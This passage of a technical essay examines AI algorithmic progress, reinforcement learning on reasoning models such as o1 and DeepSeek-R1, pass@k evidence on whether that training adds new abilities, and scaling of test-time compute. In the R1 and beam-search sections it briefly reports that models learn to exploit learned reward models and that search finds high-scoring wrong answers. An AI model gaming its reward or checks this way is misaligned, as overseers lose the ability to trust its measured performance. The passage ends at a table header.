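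Scale-dependence may also affect which ideas people find. A University of Chicago team argued in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A reader of the LessWrong copy replied that the three largest were all first developed at tiny scale. The reader has a good case for the Transformer, which clearly beat the LSTM even in Gundlach and colleagues' small runs, though those runs alone could not have shown how valuable it would become. The Chinchilla rule fits the Chicago team's argument better. It saves almost no compute at 10^19 FLOP, so a laboratory limited to that scale would have had little reason to look for it.

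### Prompts, tools and reasoning in units of training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) applies the same conversion to techniques that developers add after pretraining. For each technique, it estimates how much more training compute a model without it would need to reach the same score. The estimates rely on published results, not new experiments.

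| Technique | Multiplier | Inference compute, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting, school mathematics | about 9 | up to 10 |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts and arithmetic, about 1 on translation | 1 |
| LATS, a program that makes the model test and revise many attempts at a coding task | over 10 | about 80 |
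| Cleaned technical text, plus a majority vote over many answers | over 2,000 on two mathematics tests, over 6 on two science tests | over 64 and over 16 |
| InstructGPT | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many academic tests | 1 |

Many of the multipliers are lower bounds that depend on which models existed. The multiplier of 9 for chain-of-thought prompting is the ratio between the sizes of two PaLM models, 540 billion and 62 billion parameters. The smaller model with the prompt beat the larger one without it, and there was no larger PaLM to compare it with. Without the prompt, performance improved slowly with size, and extrapolating that trend to the smaller model's prompted score would give a factor of about 200, though the trend rests on only two models.

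The multipliers also count only training compute. LATS let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute. But LATS takes about 80 times as much compute for every problem, while a developer does a larger training run only once. A multiplier of 10 is therefore worth much more to someone with one hard problem than to a company that answers millions of questions a day.

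For some techniques, Davidson and colleagues give no number. Software that lets a model plan, act and keep notes has enabled GPT-4 to play Minecraft and run chemistry experiments. The plain model can't perform such tasks, so there is no baseline score from which to estimate how much more training would be needed to match the gain. They also decline to estimate how a technique's multiplier changes with model size, though it can change a great deal, as it does for chain-of-thought prompting.

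Ho and Berg (2025), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimate that the shift from conventional to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it again came with much more inference compute. This is a single figure for a typical gain, and Forethought knows of no study that measures how the multiplier for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks changes with compute. Forethought expects the benefit to grow with scale, because a model must already solve some problems before training can reward its successes.

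### Measuring progress with compute held fixed

In November 2026 Davidson proposed a way to measure the value of an idea without including growth in compute. He wanted to know whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could set off runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips. Such systems would not benefit from efficiency gains that appear only in ever larger training runs.

In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the usual calculation gives a gain of about 3.3. Davidson would instead train a small version of the 2026 model on the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that version, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5. The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 comes from the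 larger training run in 2026.

Davidson expects this difference to be small in practice, because he guesses that companies compare new methods with recent ones every few months. The formula for f also gives a small difference if the curves are no further apart than those of the LSTM and the early Transformer. Tripling the new method's compute would then inflate the multiplier by a factor of about 1.4, whereas going from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP would inflate it a hundredfold. A recent baseline also stops an old invention from counting again each year. But Davidson does not have the companies' data, and he calls on them to publish it.

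The distinction also matters for long-run estimates. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought estimated that the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold along the historical path of rising compute, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer.

Even a comparison at fixed training compute leaves out the compute that researchers use to find the new method. This came up when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the pace of research at Anthropic in 2026. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration of late 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, cites critics who reply that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even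 faster. METR and the critics could both be right if much of the extra compute went into experiments.

### Whether the accounting turns ideas into scaling

Measuring an idea's benefit in FLOP does not make the idea a form of compute. Ho and colleagues keep the two separate until the last step, when they multiply a millionfold increase in compute by a 22,000-fold gain from better methods. Anyone who then quotes only the product and calls it scale can fairly be accused of counting ideas as compute. For example, attributing the progress since 2014 to 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute hides the Transformer's contribution.

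The accounting can also make the opposite mistake and credit ideas with gains that came from compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares algorithmic progress to the residual in studies of economic growth, the part of growth that measured inputs leave unexplained. In the usual model, capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, and researchers calculate A by dividing capability by T. The paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative,

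capability = min(A, T) × T

in which good algorithms help only as far as there is compute to use them. Suppose that A is already very large and nobody improves it further. Capability is then T × T, and dividing by T gives a measured A that rises exactly as fast as compute. The calculation reports steady algorithmic progress when all that has changed is the size of the runs.

A multiplier of 29 means that an LSTM would have needed 29 times as much compute to match the Transformer, but it doesn't explain why attention works better, and nobody could have worked out the Transformer's design from the LSTM's loss curve. This is a problem for the any-input reading, which requires an input that developers can measure and increase in advance. They can't do that with ideas, because the multiplier is known only after somebody has found the method and tested it. Ho and colleagues' trend does forecast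 that the compute needed for a given performance will halve every eight months, but the forecast is based on elapsed time, which developers don't control.

The conversion fails if the old method's loss levels off above the loss the new method reaches. Suppose an old method can never get below a loss of 2.0, however large the run, and a new one reaches 1.95. No value of C makes the old method match, so f does not exist. If the new method instead reaches a loss just above 2.0, f exists but can be enormous. With the LSTM's exponent of 0.067, halving the remaining gap to the minimum loss takes about 30,000 times as much compute, so a tiny improvement in loss would produce a huge multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this by giving the LSTM and the Transformer the same irreducible loss, 1.9. Their fits support that choice, but only at small scale, and the finite multipliers at 2023 compute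 depend on it.

When no LSTM of any size can do a task, progress can still be measured as the gain in capability at a fixed amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on a common scale, estimates progress both this way and by savings in compute. Its estimates of the capability gain range from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on that scale, so this measure is no more precise than savings in compute.

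The Transformer counts against the fixed-recipe reading if the comparison starts before 2017. If it starts in 2017, Gundlach and colleagues' results favour that reading, at least for loss on a fixed body of text. Four later refinements to the Transformer together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33 and barely changed its exponent, so most of the gain came from larger runs of much the same network. The exponent is the useful figure for the general-method reading, because Sutton argues that the winning methods are those that make better use of growing computation. An exponent of 0.089 against 0.067 measures this directly, although it comes from models small enough to train on eight graphics processors in three days.

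## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The largest change of method since 2024 came after pretraining. That year OpenAI released o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy rose as it reasoned for longer. OpenAI disclosed little about the training, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and described its training method in detail. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. Chain-of-thought prompts had shown models how to write out their steps, whereas RLVR lets a model find out by trial and error which steps lead to right answers. If models discover new ways to reason through this process, not all of their capability comes from pretraining. But they may only be learning to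 do reliably what they could already do occasionally, which would fit the elicitation reading, that post-training draws out capabilities models already have.

### Learning from checked answers

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model first writes a group of answers to one question, 16 in DeepSeek's case. A program then gives each answer a reward, r. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. The algorithm next calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

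A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

G is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

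Finally, the algorithm updates the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. For each answer it maximises

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL

Here ρ_i is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1 in a single update. D_KL measures drift from a reference model, much like the β term in InstructGPT's training. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to hold the model near its starting point. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, estimates advantages with a second trained network. GRPO saves compute by using the group average instead.

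DeepSeek first applied this method to its base model V3 without first training it on demonstrations of reasoning, and called the result R1-Zero. It prompted the model only to give its reasoning and then an answer, and encouraged that format with a second reward, weighted equally with the one for accuracy. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because models learn to exploit them in long training runs. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions per step. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 answers.

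The answers also grew longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Part of the improvement depended on allowing longer answers. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, accuracy and answer length both jumped.

R1-Zero sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer and was weak at tasks such as writing. For R1, DeepSeek therefore collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning for an initial round of fine-tuning, then ran two stages of reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning in between. It also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's scores.

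*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Like InstructGPT's fine-tuning, it brought a large gain for little compute. R1-Zero fits the general-method reading better than InstructGPT does, because people supplied the problems and the checks but hardly any examples of how to reason.

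### One attempt or 256

Whether R1-Zero gained new abilities depends partly on how many attempts its base model gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. For a whole test, researchers average pass@k over the problems.

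Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

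The curves can cross because training may improve performance on some problems at the expense of others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. It averages 5.5% at k = 1 and 96% at k = 256. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the averages become 45% at k = 1 and 50% at k = 256.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions that its base model could already reach. On the 2024 AIME, the base model also solved almost all the problems that the trained model solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though the team checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from R1's written solutions beat its base model across the whole range of k, presumably because R1 supplied methods that the base model lacked.

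These results support the elicitation reading, since the base models solved the problems without further training. But the results don't fit it perfectly, because a technique that only brought out existing abilities should not make some problems harder to solve.

Experiments with wrong or meaningless rewards support it too. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points for correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also helped. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. Shao and colleagues found that training made it reason by writing out code more often, a habit it already had from pretraining. The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. A gain on a Qwen model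 alone is therefore weak evidence that the model learned something from a particular reward.

### Lucky guesses and rare successes

A success among hundreds of attempts doesn't always show ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for five of six on the AIME, leaving out one ambiguous AIME case. The base models also caught up in programming, where luck helps much less because the code must pass every test.

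Even a valid solution may be of little practical use. If 1% of 256 answers are right, a user without a program to check them can't tell which two or three are correct, and a majority vote would probably choose a wrong one. For that user, a model that succeeds on its first attempt has a capability that the base model lacks.

The elicitation reading also needs some limit on k because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. They consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic, but no experiment can establish how rare a success can be and still count as evidence of a latent ability.

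### Problems that the base model never solved

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models had not trained for long enough. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The ProRL team reported solution strategies beyond the base model's, and the small model rivalled larger ones on some benchmarks. To keep training stable, the team limited the model's drift and reset parts of the process during the run.

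The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, training usually raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1,024. But when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone, its pass@1,024 rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

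Cheng and colleagues don't treat a rise in pass@k as proof that a model has learned new strategies. In their mathematical account, training changes only how often the model uses each strategy in a fixed set, which is enough to raise or lower pass@k. For example, if a model goes from using the only valid strategy once in 10,000 attempts to once in 100, pass@1,024 rises from about 10% to almost 100%.

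They also sorted the Qwen model's answers by method. After training, it used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that those methods were new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

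#### Combining steps

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on single steps lets a model solve problems that need several. The researchers invented four small algebraic systems, including one based on knitting instructions and one on a simplified Enigma machine, so that pretraining could not have covered the problems. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on one-step calculations, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. After training, 22.6% of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts became solvable, meaning the trained model succeeded at least one time in eight. On these newly solvable problems, it succeeded about 60% of the time on average.

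Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the earlier account of chain-of-thought prompting. Raising the success rate per step from 30% to 70% raises the rate for a five-step chain from 0.24% to 16.8%. The model can now sometimes solve a problem that looked impossible, although training has only improved skills it already had.

A defender of the elicitation reading can object that the base model still succeeds 0.24% of the time. At that rate, it has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The objection is weaker for longer problems. With ten steps, the base model would need about 170,000 attempts on average to succeed once, while the trained model would need about 35. Whether the trained model has a new capability then depends on whether "capability" means solving the individual steps or the whole problem.

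Alongside these gains, some Llama and Gemma models got worse at single steps they had previously done well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards higher average performance even when particular skills decline.

#### Help with the hardest problems

GRPO gives a model no learning signal from a question when every answer in the group is wrong, so the model can't learn from problems beyond its reach. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it barely solved or just failed to solve. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems and ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the process three times.

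Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself because the training used a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can add new methods. However, the training used only about 60 worked examples and was mostly reinforcement learning.

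#### Controlling what pretraining contains

Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial base model was pretrained on, which makes it hard to prove that an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, therefore trained their own models from scratch. Each had 100 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic story problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained the models further with GRPO on problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

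On problems of the familiar length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Training on problems that were far too hard did not raise pass@128.

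Pretraining still limited what reinforcement learning could do. When Zhang and colleagues put the same arithmetic into a new kind of story, reinforcement learning failed if that kind had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. At 1%, it worked even for long problems. For the same total compute, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. This agrees with Millidge's view that much of reasoning models' ability comes from mid-training.

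This experiment is the best evidence against a strict elicitation reading, because the researchers knew that pretraining had contained no problems with more than 10 operations. It also explains why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, and in the controlled experiment too, reinforcement learning added nothing at large k on heavily covered problems. The models were tiny and the problems artificial, so the boundary may lie elsewhere for large models. All of these experiments are consistent with a looser reading, in which pretraining must supply the basic steps.

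### A scaling curve with a ceiling

If developers can keep increasing reinforcement learning compute, the gains may follow a scaling law of their own. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems. They measured the pass rate R on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

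C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, close to the value for the paper's best method, the model has made 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. With a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. These extrapolations are short compared with those in pretraining. For instance, the scaling law for rewritten text in Roberts and colleagues' study held at 33 times the compute of the runs used to fit it.

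Some changes of method raised the ceiling in these experiments, and others mainly changed how fast the model approached it.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | not the main effect |
| A different loss function (CISPO or GSPO in place of DAPO) | rose by a large margin | CISPO also faster than DAPO |
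| Longer answers, from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | rose | slower at first |
| Larger batches of questions | rose | slower at first |
| Generating new answers while training continues | about the same | much faster |
| Other ways of scaling the advantages | about the same | about the same |

The effects depended on the rest of the recipe. When the team combined the best choices and then undid them one at a time, most reversals slowed training but barely changed the ceiling. More precise arithmetic, for example, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the combined recipe but still helped Scout. Model size also had a large effect. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

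Developers can't choose a recipe by seeing which does best in a short run, because some methods that led at low compute had lower performance ceilings. Khatri and colleagues link this to Sutton's "bitter lesson". Their fitted curves can reveal such methods early, but only when training is stable.

It is less clear whether these predictions carry over to other tasks. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to benchmarks in several fields and then nearly doubled the compute. The predictions held well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning. Cheng and colleagues also compared the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. The two were almost identical over the fitted range. Beyond it, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to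 the line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. A short run may therefore not show where the ceiling is, or whether it is near.

This evidence is mixed for the any-input reading. Reinforcement learning compute can be measured in a unit, and curves from shorter runs predicted the results of longer ones. But the curve fitted to the best recipe levelled off at a pass rate of 0.61, and more compute under the same recipe would not raise it much beyond that. A higher pass rate would take a better method, longer answers or a larger model.

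### Ten thousand times the compute

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to estimate how much reinforcement learning compute improves performance. He found that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. If that rate is steady, the increase in reinforcement learning compute is the square of the increase in inference compute, so matching the gain from 3 times as much inference compute would take about 10 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

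Ord argues that developers could make such increases only because they started with almost no reinforcement learning compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, for example, could have grown only 27-fold before it used as much compute as its pretraining. Epoch AI's earlier forecast, *How far can reasoning models scale*, similarly argued that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3, it would soon account for most of the compute in the largest training runs. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. At that rate, another 10,000-fold increase would take between six and seven years.

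Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with Ord that when a model can solve a task with more inference compute, adding that compute is often the more efficient way to improve. But it describes the data on reinforcement learning as thin, and says the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Khatri and colleagues' results make that plausible, because changing the recipe alone produced large gains at the same compute.

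Epoch AI also argues that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference compute. Ord's exchange rate doesn't apply to those tasks. This is essentially the same dispute as the one over pass@k. If Yue and colleagues are right, such tasks are rare in mathematics and programming. If Zhang and colleagues' result carries over to large models, they should be more common wherever pretraining supplied the individual steps but not longer combinations of them.

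In the forum version, *How well does RL scale*, Ord explains the poor conversion rate by arguing that reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting models make good use of longer chains of thought. At a fixed answer length, he finds some improvement, but not enough to drive AI progress. Reinforcement learning compute and inference compute therefore depend on each other, much as chain-of-thought prompting and model size did. R1-Zero's base model would probably have gained little from being allowed to write 65,536 tokens, and the trained model would have lost much of its advantage if DeepSeek had limited it to a few hundred.

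## Spending more compute on each answer

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on the AIME against the compute used for each answer, with compute on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy rose steadily on the chart, and people soon wrote of new scaling laws. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* explains that accuracy on such a chart rises linearly only while compute rises exponentially. If one tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the next 15 points take another tenfold increase. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says that the limits on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining.

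A model can use extra inference compute to reason longer, make many separate attempts, search step by step for a good solution, or revise earlier answers. Each method also needs something besides compute, such as a reliable checker or a trained habit of noticing mistakes, and each eventually stops helping.

### Longer reasoning

Like R1-Zero, o1 learned through reinforcement learning to check its steps and try other approaches, and OpenAI's figures suggest that this training mattered a great deal. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, scored 9.3% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt and 13.4% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt, which may have used about as much compute as GPT-4o's 64, since ARC Prize found that o1 took 70 hours on 400 puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

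Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote simple counting questions with irrelevant material in the middle. Typically, they stated that you have an apple and an orange, added statements about probability, and asked how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned longer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the prompt had five distractions.

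The result for R1 is harder to interpret. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and compared the short ones with the long ones, so R1 may have written more because it was already going wrong. When they set the amount of reasoning through the prompt, R1's steep fall in accuracy disappeared, but Claude's decline remained. They also designed the tasks to expose this kind of failure, and longer reasoning did no harm on ordinary arithmetic tests.

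Later studies look for the point where a model should have stopped. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cuts a chain of thought at several places and measures how accurately the model answers from each. If L(k) is the number of reasoning tokens up to cut k, P(k) the accuracy there, k* the earliest cut with the highest accuracy, and n the end of the chain, then

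overthinking ratio = (L(n) − L(k*)) / L(n)

accuracy degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

Suppose accuracy peaks at 90% after 4,000 tokens and falls to 80% by the end, at 10,000 tokens. The overthinking ratio is then 60% and the degradation is 10 points. The degradation cannot be negative, because k* is defined as the best cut, so random variation in the measurements will make it look somewhat larger than it is.

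The two measures separate wasted reasoning from reasoning that harms accuracy. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a model that only repeats itself uses more compute but is still right. In other cases, models abandon a correct answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks these cases by recording each change of answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines, and that models tend to reason too long about easy problems and too little about hard ones.

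### Many attempts and a way to choose

Repeated sampling needs no change to the model. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves (average pass@k). On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best system at the time with one attempt.

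For most models and tasks, coverage c after k attempts roughly followed

c = exp(a k^b)

where a and b are fitted negative numbers. A curve through the two SWE-bench figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It gives 27% at five attempts, close to the 30% that Brown and colleagues measured, and 39% at 25. Extended to 2,500 attempts, which they did not try, it gives about 70%. Each tenfold increase therefore adds a little less than the one before.

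These gains are useful only if something can pick out the successful attempts. Tests can do this for software, although 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. For mathematics problems without such a checker, Brown and colleagues tried majority votes and a reward model. As Llama 3 8B went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on MATH, a set of competition problems, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best method for choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

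Voting levels off because, with enough votes, the score becomes the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most common one. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and spreads its errors over many wrong answers, a large enough vote is almost always right. But a large vote is almost always wrong if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, even though a single attempt would be right 30% of the time.

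A better checker can raise this limit. On the AIME, o1 scored 83% with a vote over 64 attempts and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000, though each exam has only 15 problems. In a programming olympiad, a version of o1 scored 156 points with 50 random submissions per problem and 213 with 50 chosen ones. It scored 362 when OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem.

### Search and revision

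Search uses the checker before an answer is finished. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a process reward model, which estimates after each step how likely a solution is to succeed. In beam search, a language model writes several possible first steps, the reward model scores them, and the language model continues from the highest-scoring ones.

On MATH, beam search clearly beat choosing among complete answers when the compute budget was small, but it often did worse when the budget was large. Snell and colleagues traced this to errors in the reward model. A more thorough search found more wrong solutions that scored highly, including some that ended in pointless repetition and others only one or two steps long. More beam search lowered accuracy on easy problems but helped on moderately hard ones. No method made much progress on the hardest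 fifth.

Snell and colleagues note that asking existing models to correct their own answers rarely helped, so they fine-tuned a model to revise its answers, using examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a right one. Its accuracy kept improving beyond four revisions. But it had been trained to revise only wrong answers, and it turned about 38% of its correct answers into incorrect ones. They therefore needed a vote or a checker to choose the best answer from the whole series.

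Because different methods suited different problems, Snell and colleagues chose the method by difficulty. Revision alone worked best on easy problems, and a mixture of revision and fresh attempts worked best on hard ones. Matching the method to difficulty performed as well as the usual method of choosing among separate answers, while using as little as a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem.

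Newer comparisons also find that the best method varies. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that it depends on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem. With the right choice, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on 500 MATH problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models and found that no method was always best. For a given type of model, however, results from the best available method kept improving as the compute budget grew. Longer reasoning can therefore fail to help even when spending the same compute another way would.

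### Paying once or paying for every answer

Researchers compared training and inference compute before language models could reason at length. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 small networks to play Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself and searches a tree of possible continuations before each move. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training compute let a network play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position.

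Jones was surprised that the two factors were similar in size, because he had expected inference to need much less compute than training. He suggested that search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

In language models, inference compute seems to substitute for training compute at a similar rate. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared public models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. He estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes about 25 times as much inference compute, although his token counts, 1.6 million against 111,300, imply a factor of only about 14. He also finds that in every period scores level off past a certain number of tokens, though that number is higher for newer models.

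These ratios leave out how often people use the model, which matters because a company pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning with every answer. Suppose that training costs $100 million and each answer costs 1 cent, and that either ten times the training or ten times the inference would bring the same improvement. The extra training costs $900 million, and the extra inference costs 9 cents per answer. The extra inference is cheaper up to 10 billion answers. At 100 billion answers it costs $9 billion, ten times as much as the extra training. If the extra training also makes the model larger, its answers cost more too, and the break-even point rises above 10 billion answers.

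Snell and colleagues allowed for this when they compared a small model using extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger. By the usual estimates of 6N FLOP per training token and 2N per token in use, the small model can use k times as much compute per answer for the same total, where

k = M + 3(M − 1) D/Y

M is the ratio of the models' sizes, D the number of training tokens and Y the number of tokens the larger model processes in use. For M = 14, k is 404 when Y is a tenth of D, 53 when they are equal and 18 when Y is ten times D. The small model often did better when Y was small relative to D, even on some hard problems, but when Y was relatively large it kept its advantage only on the easier ones. More pretraining worked better on the hardest problems, so Snell and colleagues concluded that pretraining and inference compute may not be fully interchangeable.

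### How much of the gain came from longer answers

In October 2025, Toby Ord tried to split the improvement from reasoning models between better answers of the same length and longer answers. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. For each test, he drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and read off its expected score at the older model's answer length. He attributed the gap between that score and the older model's score to reinforcement learning, and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

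| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
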